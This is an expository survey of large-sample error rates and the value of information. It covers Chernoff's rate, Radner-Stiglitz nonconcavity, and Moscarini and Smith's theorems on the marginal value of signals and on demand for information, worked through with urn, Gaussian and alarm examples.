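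The constants can still be large. With the Gaussian signal, equal costs for the two mistakes and 100 readings, the chance of a wrong decision is about 2.9 in ten million under an even prior. For a decision maker who starts with a probability of 0.01 for H, the chance calculated from her own prior is about 0.5 in ten million. Her strong prior reduces the error as much as 13 more readings would, and it remains equivalent to about 13 readings as n grows.

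Tamuz shows that the rate is the same for any decision problem with finitely many actions and a unique best action in each state. It also holds for at least one problem with infinitely many actions, in which the decision maker names a number and her loss is the squared error. At belief q, her chance of error in the simple bet is the smaller of q and 1 − q. Her expected squared loss, q(1 − q), is always between half that chance and the full chance, so the two fall at the same exponential rate.

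### An exchange rate between samples

Chernoff wanted to compare statistical tests. If two tests have indices ρ₁ and ρ₂, he defined the relative efficiency of the first to the second as

e = log ρ₁ / log ρ₂,

and showed that, for large samples, n observations with the first test give about the same chances of error as e·n observations with the second. The reason is that ρ₁ⁿ = ρ₂^(e·n).

For the Gaussian signal against the urn, e = 0.125/0.0204 = 6.12, so one reading is worth about six balls. This ratio is already accurate for samples of moderate size. With an even prior, the chance of a wrong bet is 0.0228 after 16 readings and 0.0230 after 98 balls.

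Measured by the chance of a mistake, one day of the alarm is worth 1.25 balls whether the machine is faulty or working. When she instead compares the typical growth of the log-odds, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives, a day is worth 1.78 balls with a faulty machine but only 0.88 with a working one, so she could not say which source is faster without knowing the state.

Kallenberg (1982), in *Chernoff Efficiency and Deficiency*, contrasts Chernoff's measure with one by the statistician R. R. Bahadur, which treats the two kinds of error unequally. Under Chernoff's measure, the chances of both errors go to zero. It is therefore the natural measure for a Bayesian with a fixed prior and fixed payoffs, who has no reason to hold either chance of error constant while the other falls.

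### The factor of 1/√n

Besides the exponent, Cramér derived an expansion that multiplies the exponential by 1/√n and a constant, with corrections that shrink as n grows. The expansion required the distribution to have a continuous part, as the Gaussian signal does. It did not cover the urn, because the log-likelihood ratio of a ball takes only two values.

Höglund (1979), in *A Unified Formulation of the Central Limit Theorem*, describes how later work filled the gap. In 1959 David Blackwell and Joseph Hodges dealt with sums that move in equal steps, as the urn's do, and found the same 1/√n with a slightly different constant. Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, then showed that Cramér's leading term holds in all the remaining cases. For the decision maker's mistake in state H, the term is

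βₙ ≈ exp(τ·k) · ρⁿ / (τ·σ·√(2πn)),

where σ is the standard deviation of ℓ under the density g. The constant and the 1/√n come from the expected value in Cramér's proof, once the normal curve is used to approximate the distribution of Sₙ near k. Here the central limit theorem is legitimate, because under g the event is no longer rare.

For the Gaussian signal and an even prior, k = 0, τ = 1/2 and σ = 1, so the formula gives 0.798·exp(−n/8)/√n. In state H the average of n readings is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√n, and she bets wrongly if it is below 1/2. The exact chance of that is Φ(−√n/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the chance is the same in state L.

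| Readings n | Chance of a wrong bet, Φ(−√n/2) | Upper bound, ρⁿ | With the 1/√n factor | Typical probability on the false state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.882 | 0.704 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.607 | 0.242 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 0.0228 | 0.135 | 0.0270 | 0.000335 |
| 36 | 0.00135 | 0.0111 | 0.00148 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64 | 0.0000317 | 0.000335 | 0.0000335 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 0.000000287 | 0.00000373 | 0.000000297 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

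At 100 readings the simple bound is 13 times too high, while the formula with the 1/√n factor is only about 4% too high. For a single reading, though, the formula fails, giving a chance of a wrong decision above one half. The 1/√n factor also makes the rate hard to read off a finite sample, because minus the logarithm of the exact chance, divided by n, falls to the rate of 0.125 only slowly and is still 0.151 at 100 readings.

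### Two rates of learning

The last column of the table gives the probability the decision maker puts on the false state when her log-odds equal their average, n/2. This probability falls at the rate D = 0.5 per reading, four times the rate C = 0.125 at which the chance of a mistake falls. In the interview with Bather, Chernoff described Kullback-Leibler information as "the rate at which the posterior probability approaches zero".

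After 16 readings in state H, her log-odds have mean 8 and standard deviation 4. The typical posterior puts a probability of about exp(−8), or 0.0003, on the false state. She bets wrongly when the log-odds end below zero, which is two standard deviations under their mean. The chance of this is 0.023, nearly 70 times the probability that the typical posterior gives the false state.

Her beliefs are well calibrated. With an even prior, the chance of a wrong bet is exactly the average, over all samples, of the probability she gives to the less likely state. Most samples contribute almost nothing to that average. After 16 readings, about one sample in ten leaves her less than 95% sure of either state, and those samples account for about 86% of her mistakes. As the number of readings grows, such uncertain samples become rarer, but the contribution of a typical sample shrinks much faster, so the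 uncertain ones still account for most of the average.

In the Gaussian case, the factor of four arises because the exponent depends on the square of a distance. In state H the sample mean is typically near 1, a distance of 1 from the mean in state L, and the evidence against L grows at the rate 1²/2. A sample misleads her if its mean falls below the midpoint, a distance of only 1/2, and the probability of that falls at the rate (1/2)²/2. Chernoff showed that when the two states give the signal nearly the same distribution, one can approximate ρ by treating the observations as normal, and the ratio of D to C is then close to four. For the urn it is 3.97. For the alarm, which is far from normal, D is 5.6 times C if the machine is faulty and 2.8 times C if it is working.

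The difference matters to anyone who must fix the number of signals in advance. It typically takes 9 Gaussian readings or 57 balls to make her 99% sure, but 22 readings or 133 balls to bring the chance of a wrong bet down to 1%. To be sure to within one chance in a million, she typically needs 28 readings, but making a wrong bet that unlikely takes 91. V(n) also averages over the misleading samples, so the gap between it and the value of full information shrinks at the slower rate.

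## Why the first few signals may be worth little or nothing, 1984 to 2024

Chernoff's rate describes large samples. In small samples, a decision maker whose prior is far from the threshold belief may gain nothing from her first few signals. Later signals may then be worth more than earlier ones, whereas further units of most goods are worth less. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz drew attention to this pattern in 1984, in a chapter called *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. If the value of information were concave, each further unit would be worth no more than the one before.

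### Three balls that change nothing

In the urn example with the simple bet, suppose the decision maker gives H a prior probability of 0.2. Her log-odds start at −1.386 and each green ball adds 0.405, so she needs a lead of four green balls before she bets on H. Three green balls raise her probability of H only to 0.458. She therefore bets on L whatever the first three balls are, so V(1), V(2) and V(3) all equal V(0) = 0.8.

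A fourth ball matters only if all four are green. In state H this happens with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and she then wins a bet she would have lost. In state L it happens with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and she loses a bet she would have won. The four balls together are worth 0.2 × 0.1296 − 0.8 × 0.0256 = 0.0054.

The first three balls were still necessary, because one ball on its own is worth nothing at this prior. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version in *All Substitution Is Local*. If one source of information can't give the decision maker a reason to change her action, seeing it never lowers the value of another source and may raise it. Sources can reduce each other's value only when one of them can change her action. With an even prior, for example, the first ball decides the bet, and the second is then worth nothing because at worst it returns her to even odds.

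### Radner and Stiglitz's theorem

Radner and Stiglitz measured information by the strength of a signal, θ, which is 0 for pure noise. In an urn version, the share of green balls is 1/2 + θ in state H and 1/2 − θ in state L, so the usual urn has θ = 0.1. At a prior of 0.2, one ball is worth nothing until θ reaches 0.3. Above that, it is worth θ − 0.3.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. There are finitely many states and finitely many possible outcomes of the signal. It has two main assumptions:

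- The probabilities of the outcomes are differentiable in θ at θ = 0, so they change smoothly as the signal gets stronger.
- There is a best decision rule that, as θ goes to 0, approaches one and the same action for every outcome.

Under these assumptions, the value of information has slope zero at θ = 0. Let a₀ be the action she would take on her prior, and suppose she follows the best rule for some small θ. If the outcomes were pure noise, this rule could do no better than a₀, so any gain must come from the shift in the outcome probabilities, which is roughly proportional to θ. But when θ is small, the rule chooses an action close to a₀ whatever the outcome. Her payoff then barely depends on the outcome, so moving probability from one outcome to another barely changes it. The gain is therefore θ multiplied by something that goes to zero as θ does.

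The theorem can also hold when small amounts of information change the action. If she must name a number and her loss is the squared error, every ball changes her answer. With an even prior, the first ball moves it from 1/2 to 1/2 + θ or 1/2 − θ. That ball reduces her expected loss by θ², which also has slope zero at θ = 0, because a small change in a nearly optimal answer barely changes the expected loss.

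Free information never has negative value, so if the value of information has a slope of zero at the start, any information that is ever worth something must show increasing returns over some range.

### When the theorem fails

The condition on the decision rule fails for someone whose prior is exactly at the threshold. With an even prior, a green ball makes her bet on H and a red one on L, however small θ is. One ball is then worth θ, so the slope is 1 even at θ = 0.

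The theorem can also fail because of the signal. Chade and Schlee give an example in which one outcome never occurs in state L and occurs in state H with a small probability that grows with θ. When θ is small, the signal usually barely changes the decision maker's belief but occasionally makes her certain of H, and its value grows in proportion to θ. Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and outcomes, provided that her best action is unique and changes continuously with her belief, and that the signal does not become informative too quickly.

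De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition that depends only on the signal. If the expected distance between the posterior and the prior, divided by θ, goes to zero as θ does, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero for every decision maker. If this ratio doesn't go to zero, then under general assumptions the marginal value is positive for some payoffs. In the urn with an even prior, the belief always moves by exactly θ, so the ratio is 1, and the marginal value is positive for the undecided bettor.

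These results measure information by the strength of a signal. To apply them to the number of signals, we need to define a fraction of a signal. The average of n Gaussian readings with variance 1 is normal with variance 1/n and contains all the evidence in the readings, so a reading with variance 10 counts as a tenth of a reading with variance 1. Chade and Schlee point out that this measure violates their smoothness condition, because the first small fraction of a reading separates the two states too quickly.

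*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that the initial marginal value of information depends on how the best action changes near the prior. If the best action stays the same near the prior, the initial marginal value is still zero. If the prior is at a threshold between actions, it is infinite. If the best action changes smoothly with the belief, it is positive and finite. The urn behaves similarly in the number-naming problem. With an even prior, the first ball reduces the expected loss by 0.0100 and the second by 0.0092, so returns fall from the start.

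They also consider evidence that arrives as rare events. A decision maker away from the threshold can then gain from the start if a single event would change her action. In the machine alarm example, if she gives a fault a prior probability of 0.2, one alarm raises it to 0.71 and changes her bet. The first day is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.012. This is more than the first five balls are worth together, although a day of the alarm is worth only 1.25 balls by Chernoff's measure.

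### The whole curve for Gaussian readings

For Gaussian readings, V(n) has a closed form. In the simple bet, the threshold for the total log-likelihood ratio is k = log[(1 − q)/q], where q is the prior on H. After n readings, the total is normal with variance n, and its mean is n/2 in state H and −n/2 in state L. The chance that it ends on the correct side of k, averaged over the two states, is

V(n) = q·Φ(√n/2 − k/√n) + (1 − q)·Φ(√n/2 + k/√n).

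With q = 0.2, k is 1.386 and the formula gives V(1) = 0.814, V(2) = 0.842 and V(3) = 0.867. The first reading is worth half as much as the second:

| Signal | Urn, prior 0.2 | Alarm, prior 0.2 | Gaussian, prior 0.2 | Gaussian, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.0120 | 0.014 | 0.191 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| 4th | 0.0054 | 0.0068 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
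| 5th | 0.0019 | 0.0054 | 0.017 | 0.027 |

After the fourth ball, the value of each further ball goes up and down (the sixth is worth 0.0065 and the seventh 0.0028). Odd-numbered balls add little because the lead after an odd number of draws is also odd, so she needs a lead of five to change her bet.

Differentiating V(n) gives the marginal value of a small fraction of a reading,

V′(n) = √(q(1 − q)) / (2√(2πn)) · exp(−n/8 − k²/(2n)).

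The factor exp(−n/8) is Chernoff's ρⁿ, which dominates in large samples. The factor exp(−k²/(2n)) matters in small samples because, unless k is zero, it falls to zero extremely fast as n approaches zero. At a prior of 0.2, the first tenth of a reading is worth less than 0.000001, although a full reading is worth 0.014. With an even prior, k is zero, so this factor equals 1 and the marginal value falls from the start.

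Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2008), in *The demand for information*, obtain the curve by treating information as the observation of a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, whose average drift depends on the state. If the drift is 0 in L and 1 in H and the path has variance 1 per unit of time, watching it for a time n is worth as much as n Gaussian readings. The value then satisfies

∂V/∂n = ½·q²(1 − q)²·∂²V/∂q².

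A change of variables turns this into the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out along a rod. The stopping value v corresponds to the initial temperature. Temperature changes only where its profile curves, and v is straight except at its kink. At n = 0 the marginal value is therefore zero at every prior except the threshold, where it is infinite. As n grows, the kink smooths out and its curvature spreads to priors further away. Keppo and his colleagues relate this to the option pricing formula, since an option's payoff also consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink.

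They find that the marginal value rises along a convex curve, becomes concave around its peak, and finally falls along a convex curve. At a prior of 0.2, the peak comes at about 1.4 readings and the final convex phase begins at about 2.7. At a prior of 0.05, the peak comes later, at 4.2 readings.

Their results also hold approximately for separate signals that are each weak, and the urn fits them quite well. By Chernoff's measure, one reading is equivalent to about six balls, so a peak at 1.4 readings corresponds to roughly nine balls. If we add the urn's marginal values in pairs to remove the zigzag, the most valuable pair is the ninth and tenth balls, worth 0.0094 together.

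### What happens when signals are expensive

When the marginal value of a signal rises before it falls, a buyer never buys a small quantity, because the early signals alone are worth less than they cost and she buys them only to get to the later ones. If the marginal value fell from the start, she would buy fewer signals as the price rose, then one, then none.

Suppose each Gaussian reading costs c, in the same units as the payoff, and she must decide in advance how many to buy. At a prior of 0.2, three readings are worth 0.067 in total, an average of 0.0223 each, which no other number of readings exceeds. She therefore buys three if c is just below 0.0223 and none if it is just above. For the urn, demand drops from about twenty balls to none when the price rises past about 0.0037 per ball.

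At a price of 0.02 per reading, a buyer who compares the price only with the value of the next reading would buy none, because the first is worth 0.014. She would do better to buy four, which together cost 0.08 and are worth 0.088.

Keppo and his colleagues find that the same sudden drop occurs in general. The 2005 working-paper version, *The Demand for Information*, adds that the smallest amount worth spending on information is, on average, more than 2.5% of the payoffs at stake. In the example with three readings, it is 6.7%. Demand is highest when the buyer is most uncertain and falls to zero when the buyer is nearly sure.

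Chade and Schlee list consequences that Radner and Stiglitz had already noted, including that people will tend to specialise in producing information. A similar effect appears when someone has a fixed number of measurements for choosing the best of many alternatives. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that if the alternatives look identical at first, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to spread the measurements evenly.

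### Does it depend on how one measures information?

Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that the marginal value depends on how one measures the quantity of information. But changing the units doesn't remove the problem. Chade and Schlee show that if value minus cost is lower at one quantity of information than at some smaller and some larger quantity, it stays lower however the scale is stretched or squeezed, because rescaling changes the cost along with the value.

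Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information in a signal by how far it is expected to move the belief from the prior, using a convex measure of distance. One example is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many signals contain the same amount of information, and he assumes the decision maker gets the one that is best for her decision. The value of information is then concave, and its slope at zero is positive.

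The proof uses a coin toss to decide whether the decision maker receives the best signal of a small amount of information or the best signal of a large amount. In the simplest version of the measure, the expected amount is halfway between the two amounts, and the expected value is halfway between the two values. The best signal of the halfway amount must be at least as good as this lottery, so its value is at least the average of the two values.

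The same method works with the urn. At a prior of 0.2, seeing three balls is worth nothing, but a 15% chance of seeing twenty, which is also three balls on average, is worth 0.011. In Whitmeyer's framework, the best small signals for a confident decision maker resemble the alarm. They usually leave her slightly surer of her current bet and occasionally give her a good reason to change it.

Whitmeyer finds that if the decision maker instead gets the worst signal of each amount, small amounts are worth nothing at almost any prior when there are finitely many states and actions.

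Increasing returns come from a restriction on the available signals, so his result is a good reason not to treat them as a property of information itself. A decision maker who can design her own signals, or buy lotteries over samples, can avoid them. But someone who chooses the number of draws from a given source faces such a restriction. For her, Radner and Stiglitz's point holds in a qualified form, since whether returns rise at first depends on her prior, her payoffs and the kind of evidence. For whole Gaussian readings and the simple bet, the second reading is worth more than the first only if her prior is below about 0.31 or above about 0.69.

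Returns can rise without limit. In an example by Chade and Schlee, the decision maker chooses the scale a of a project that pays 2a in one state and 2a − a² in the other. If the first state were certain, the best scale would be infinite. With an even prior and Gaussian readings, the expected payoff after n readings is V(n) = 1.5 + 0.5eⁿ, so each reading is worth 2.7 times as much as the one before. Returns can keep rising only if payoffs are unbounded, because a bounded value cannot keep accelerating. With finitely many states and actions, payoffs are bounded, and Moscarini and Smith proved that the marginal value eventually falls exponentially.

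## Moscarini and Smith's theorem on the marginal value of a signal, 2002

When payoffs are bounded, the marginal value of a signal must go to zero as signals accumulate, but it doesn't have to fall with every signal. Moscarini and Smith proved that, under a few conditions on the signal, each further signal is eventually worth less than the one before, and that the marginal value falls at the rate Chernoff found for the chance of a mistake.

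With two states and two actions, the full-information gap is a weighted sum of αₙ, the chance of wrongly choosing B, and βₙ, the chance of wrongly choosing A. The value of full information is a constant, so one more signal raises V(n) by exactly as much as it shrinks the gap:

V(n+1) − V(n) = (1 − q)·m(L)·(αₙ − αₙ₊₁) + q·m(H)·(βₙ − βₙ₊₁).

An extra signal can raise one of the two error chances, as long as the other falls enough to compensate. To find the marginal value in large samples, we need to know both error chances accurately enough to subtract their values at n + 1 signals from their values at n.

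### Conditions on the signal

Moscarini and Smith place three conditions on the log-likelihood ratio ℓ. First, exp(t·|ℓ|) must have a finite average for some t > 0, which excludes fat tails. Second, the signal must sometimes point to the wrong state. Third, the possible values of ℓ must not all lie on an evenly spaced grid.

Only the grid condition excludes much. Any informative signal that can't rule out a state will sometimes favor the wrong one, because in state H the ratio f(x|L)/f(x|H) averages 1, so if it varies it must sometimes exceed 1. The condition on the tails also holds for every such signal. The proof uses the density g from Cramér's argument, which lies between the densities of the two states, and under g the log-likelihood ratio has finite moments of every order.

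### The two error chances

Their Lemma 1 gives the error chances for a decision maker who chooses B when the total log-likelihood ratio Sₙ reaches the threshold k:

αₙ = exp(−(1−τ)·k) · ρⁿ / ((1−τ)·σ·√(2πn)) · (1 + O(1/√n)),

βₙ = exp(τ·k) · ρⁿ / (τ·σ·√(2πn)) · (1 + O(1/√n)).

As before, the Hellinger transform has its minimum value, ρ, at τ, and σ is the standard deviation of ℓ under g. The relative error O(1/√n) is at most a constant times 1/√n. Bahadur and Rao published the leading term for βₙ in 1960.

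The proof starts from Cramér's identity, βₙ = ρⁿ · E_g[exp(τ·Sₙ), counted only when Sₙ < k]. Integrating by parts turns the expected value into

∫ τ · exp(τ·s) · P_g(s < Sₙ < k) ds, for s from −∞ to k.

Only values of s within a few units of k matter, as in Cramér's proof. Under g the sum Sₙ has mean zero and standard deviation σ√n, so its density near zero is about 1/(σ√(2πn)). The probability that Sₙ lands between s and k is therefore about (k − s)/(σ√(2πn)). This approximation makes the integral equal to exp(τ·k)/(τ·σ·√(2πn)), as the lemma states. The steps for αₙ are the same, starting from f(x|L) = ρ · exp(−(1−τ)·ℓ(x)) · g(x).

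The central limit theorem alone doesn't justify the approximation, because its error can be of order 1/√n, the same order as the probability of landing in a short interval. Moscarini and Smith therefore use an *Edgeworth expansion*, which adds corrections for skewness and other departures from the normal curve. The main correction is also of order 1/√n, but it is smooth, so it changes by no more than about 1/n over an interval of fixed length.

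The published statement needs two small corrections, one of them to σ. Moscarini and Smith define σ as the standard deviation of ℓ in the true state, but the formula needs the standard deviation under g. That is what appears in the version that Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády attribute to Bahadur and Rao in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012). For Gaussian readings, both standard deviations are 1. If the signal is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of one minute in L and half a minute in H, the standard deviation of ℓ is 1 in L, 0.5 in H and 0.69 under g. The error changes the constant in the formula but not ρ.

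The other repair concerns signals with finitely many outcomes. The Edgeworth expansion in the proof requires a smoothness condition, also due to Cramér, and *A Uniform-in-P Edgeworth Expansion under Weak Cramér Conditions* (2018) notes that this condition fails for any variable with finitely many values. Suppose one signal consists of a ball from the urn together with a day of the machine alarm. Its log-likelihood ratio has four possible values that do not all lie on one evenly spaced grid, so it meets Moscarini and Smith's conditions, but their proof does not cover it. A general theorem of Höglund's does cover it, showing that the relative error still goes to zero, though perhaps more slowly than 1/√n, and that is enough for the rest of the argument.

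### The full-information gap

Substituting the two error chances into the gap gives their Theorem 1:

gap(n) = c · ρⁿ/√n · (1 + O(1/√n)).

The constant c has a simple form. Write w(L) = (1 − q)·m(L) and w(H) = q·m(H) for the cost of each mistake multiplied by the prior probability of the state in which it can happen. The threshold k is the logarithm of w(L)/w(H), so both terms of the gap contain the same product of powers, and they add up to

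c = w(L)^τ · w(H)^(1−τ) / (τ·(1−τ)·σ·√(2π)).

The prior and the payoffs affect c only through w(L) and w(H), and they don't affect ρ. For the simple bet with an even prior, w(L) and w(H) are both 1/2. Gaussian readings have τ = 1/2 and σ = 1, so c = 2/√(2π) = 0.798. At a prior of 0.2, c is 0.638. If the loss from one of the two mistakes quadruples, c doubles, and about 5.5 extra readings offset that.

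The formula also implies that, in large samples, a share τ of the expected loss comes from mistakes in state L, whatever the prior and payoffs. For example, someone who gives H a prior probability of 0.01 and sees 100 Gaussian readings is over 100 times as likely to make a mistake in state H as in state L. But L is 99 times as likely as H, so mistakes in H contribute 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ to her expected loss and mistakes in L contribute 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

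Adding actions also changes only c. Suppose the decision maker can decline to bet and receive 0.8 for certain. She then bets only when her belief is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so Sₙ has two thresholds, and Lemma 1 applies to each. In state H she loses 0.2 if Sₙ is below the upper threshold and a further 0.8 if it is also below the lower one. With an even prior and Gaussian readings, the two terms add up to 0.8 times the old gap, and c falls from 0.798 to 0.638. A similar formula holds for more than two states, where the pair hardest to tell apart determines ρ.

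Statisticians already knew the form of Theorem 1. Datta and colleagues credit it to Efron and Truax, who in 1968 wrote the chance of error as a constant times exp(−n·C)/√n. Moscarini and Smith's new results begin with the marginal value of a signal.

### The marginal value

Their Theorem 2 says that

V(n+1) − V(n) = c · (1 − ρ) · ρⁿ/√n · (1 + O(1/√n)),

and that from some n onwards each signal is worth less than the one before.

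The proof subtracts two consecutive gaps:

gap(n) − gap(n+1) = c·ρⁿ/√n·(1 + O(1/√n)) − c·ρⁿ⁺¹/√(n+1)·(1 + O(1/√n)).

For large n, √n and √(n+1) are almost equal, so the second main term is about ρ times the first. The difference between the two terms is therefore about 1 − ρ times the first, a fraction that does not shrink as n grows. The error terms shrink relative to the first main term, so they eventually become negligible compared with this difference.

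To show that the marginal value falls, subtract again:

[V(n+2) − V(n+1)] − [V(n+1) − V(n)] = −c · (1 − ρ)² · ρⁿ/√n · (1 + O(1/√n)).

For large n the right-hand side is negative, so the marginal value falls with each further signal, and the ratio of each marginal value to the previous one approaches ρ.

The theorem doesn't give a threshold for n, and no single threshold works for every prior. For Gaussian readings and the simple bet, the exact curve from the last section is steepest at n = 2√(1 + k²) − 2. This is zero for an even prior, about 12 readings for a prior of one in a thousand and about 26 for one in a million, so returns keep rising for longer when she is surer at the start.

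For Gaussian readings and an even prior, the exact marginal value is Φ(√(n+1)/2) − Φ(√n/2), which we can compare with the formula:

| Readings already seen, n | Exact marginal value of the next | Theorem 2's leading term | Excess of that term | Excess of Theorem 1's leading term for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0688 | 0.0827 | 20% | 128% |
| 4 | 0.0269 | 0.0284 | 6% | 53% |
| 16 | 0.00312 | 0.00317 | 1.5% | 19% |
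| 36 | 0.000172 | 0.000174 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 64 | 0.00000392 | 0.00000393 | 0.4% | 6% |

At n = 16 the formula for the gap is 19% too high, while the formula for the marginal value is almost right. Subtracting successive gaps to get the marginal value makes the error much smaller, though one would expect it to make the error worse. With an even prior, the value of a small fraction of a reading is exactly proportional to ρⁿ/√n. The gap is the sum of all later marginal values, and its formula is too high because it treats √n as fixed over all those readings, although √n keeps growing. The marginal value formula treats √n as fixed for only one reading.

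### Why a cruder rate is not enough

Tamuz writes the chance of a mistake as exp(−C·n + o(n)), where o(n) is any term that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. This gives the exponential rate C but allows an unknown factor such as exp(√n) or 1/n⁵. Moscarini and Smith point out that a 1981 result by the statistician Erik Torgersen also leaves such a factor unknown and is therefore too weak for studying marginal values.

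For example, the gap after n signals could be ρ raised to the largest perfect square no greater than n. It would equal ρ¹⁰⁰ after 100 signals, stay there through the 120th, and drop to ρ¹²¹ at the 121st. The ratio of the exponent to n approaches 1 as n grows, so this gap satisfies the crude statement with exactly the rate C. Yet the 101st to 120th signals are worth nothing, and such flat stretches keep getting longer.

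Knowing the gap only up to a constant factor would not be enough either. If we know only that it lies between ρⁿ/√n and 2ρⁿ/√n, and ρ is above one half, the gap could stay the same after one more signal, because the ranges for n and n+1 signals overlap. Differencing works only if gap(n+1)/gap(n) converges to ρ, and that requires a constant c that is the same for every large n.

### Better signals and smaller marginal values

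If one signal has a smaller ρ than another, the ratio of its gap to the other's goes to zero as n grows. Any given decision maker therefore prefers n draws of the first signal to n draws of the second once n is large enough. Moscarini and Smith state this as a corollary to Theorem 1, although the crude rate is enough to prove it.

How large n must be depends on the prior and the payoffs. The alarm has a slightly smaller ρ than the urn, but with an even prior, one ball is worth more than one day of the alarm (V(1) is 0.600 for the urn and 0.545 for the alarm). After five signals the urn is still slightly better, at 0.683 to 0.680, but from the sixth signal on the alarm is better. At a prior of 0.2, the alarm is better from the first day. Moscarini and Smith also asserted that if neither of two signals Blackwell-dominates the other, n draws of one never dominate n draws of the other. Azrieli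 (2014) showed in *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"* that they can.

Theorem 2 also implies that one more draw of the better signal is eventually worth less than one more draw of the worse signal, because the marginal value falls like ρⁿ and ρ is smaller for the better signal. The factor 1 − ρ is larger for the better signal, but it doesn't change with n, so the difference in ρⁿ outweighs it as n grows.

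With an even prior, the first Gaussian reading is worth nearly twice as much as the first ball. The eighth and ninth readings are together worth 0.026, slightly more than the 0.023 for the eighth and ninth balls. From the tenth draw on, the balls are worth more. The 26th reading is worth 0.0008, while the 26th and 27th balls are together worth 0.0091, more than five times as much per draw.

This makes sense because the marginal values of all future signals add up to the gap. After 25 readings the gap is 0.006, and after 25 balls it is 0.154, so there is much more left to gain from balls.

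When Moscarini and Smith write that the marginal value is "higher for lower quality signals", they are comparing a reading added to many readings with a ball added to many balls. Someone who has seen 25 balls and can have either a ball or a reading next should still take the reading, which is worth 0.024. Adding the same independent evidence to two signals preserves Blackwell dominance, so a reading is worth at least as much as a ball whatever she has already seen. A seller of information, though, might notice that customers who already have many units of the better signal will pay less for another unit than customers with as many units of the worse signal will pay for another of theirs.

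### Signals on a grid

The grid condition excludes both the urn and the alarm. Kramer (2021), in *Divergence Scaling for Distribution Matching*, points out that every variable with only two values lies on a grid, since the spacing can be the distance between them. Theorem 2 therefore does not cover positive-or-negative tests or any other yes-or-no evidence of a fixed quality.

For the urn and an even prior, V(n) is 0.600, 0.600, 0.648, 0.648 and 0.683 for n = 1 to 5. Every even-numbered ball is worth nothing, however many she has already drawn, because at worst it returns her to even odds.

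The odd-numbered balls behave well. After 2j − 1 balls, the next two can change her bet only if the lead is one and both go against it. Counting the cases in which this helps her and those in which it hurts, the ball numbered 2j + 1 is worth

0.2 · (2j−1 choose j) · 0.24ʲ,

where the bracket is the number of ways to pick j balls out of 2j − 1. This gives 0.048, 0.035 and 0.028 for the third, fifth and seventh balls. Each value is 0.96·(2j+1)/(2j+2) times the one before, a ratio that approaches 0.96. Since 0.96 is ρ², the marginal value falls by a factor of ρ per ball on average, and Chernoff's rate survives. If she draws the balls in pairs after the first, the value of each pair falls steadily.

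On a grid, c varies with n. The exact formula that Györfi and colleagues quote for a grid holds only for those n at which the sum can land exactly on the threshold. For other n, Kramer gives a correction factor between exp(−τ·d) and 1, where d is the spacing of the grid. The factor depends on where the threshold falls between two grid points. For the urn its lower limit is 2/3, but c varies much less than that because the corrections to the two error chances partly cancel. With an even prior, c is 1.954 when n is odd and 1.995 when n is even. This 2% difference exactly cancels the 2% by which an even-numbered ball would otherwise shrink the gap, so that ball is worth nothing. At other priors the even-numbered balls may be worth something, but at nearly all of these priors the marginal value keeps rising and falling forever.

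The alarm shows the same effect with longer cycles. With an even prior, a single alarm in up to 25 days is enough to make her bet on a fault. The first day is worth 0.045, and the value then falls each day to 0.00006 on the 25th. The 26th day is worth 0.0075, over 100 times as much, because if there has been exactly one alarm in 25 days, a quiet 26th day makes her bet that the machine is working. On the 26th day the chance of missing a fault rises from 0.07 to 0.25, while the chance of a false report drops from 0.22 to 0.03. The 27th day is worth slightly more, 0.0083. After that the value falls again, is almost zero by the 50th day, and rises to 0.0024 on the 51st, when two alarms are no longer enough.

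## How many signals to buy, in one batch or one at a time

Suppose each signal costs p, in the same units as the payoff, and the buyer must order all her signals before seeing any. She chooses the n that maximises V(n) − p·n. In large samples each signal is worth about ρ times as much as the one before, so multiplying the price by ρ should lead her to buy about one more, and demand should grow with the logarithm of 1/p. Moscarini and Smith prove this in their Theorem 3.

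### The demand formula

To first order, her demand at low prices is

n(p) ≈ log p / log ρ = log(1/p) / C.

The factor 1/√n in the marginal value adds a correction:

n(p) ≈ [log(1/p) − ½·log(log(1/p)/C) + log(c·(1 − ρ))] / C,

where c is the constant from the formula for the full-information gap. Moscarini and Smith state that exact demand is within one signal of this formula at every price below some level.

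The buyer's demand for signals grows without limit as the price falls. If it always stayed below some number, a fixed block of further signals would be worth at least some fixed amount to her. At a low enough price, the block would cost less than that, so she would buy it.

An optimal n must also satisfy

V(n+1) − V(n) ≤ p ≤ V(n) − V(n−1),

because otherwise she would gain by buying one more signal or one fewer. For large n, c·(1 − ρ)·ρⁿ/√n approximates the marginal value on the left. Taking logarithms of the left inequality gives

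C·n + ½·log n ≥ log(1/p) + log(c·(1 − ρ)),

apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. The right inequality gives the reverse with n − 1 in place of n. The term C·n dominates, so n is close to log(1/p)/C, and putting this estimate into ½·log n gives the corrected formula. The two inequalities are one signal apart, so demand lies between the formula and the formula plus one.

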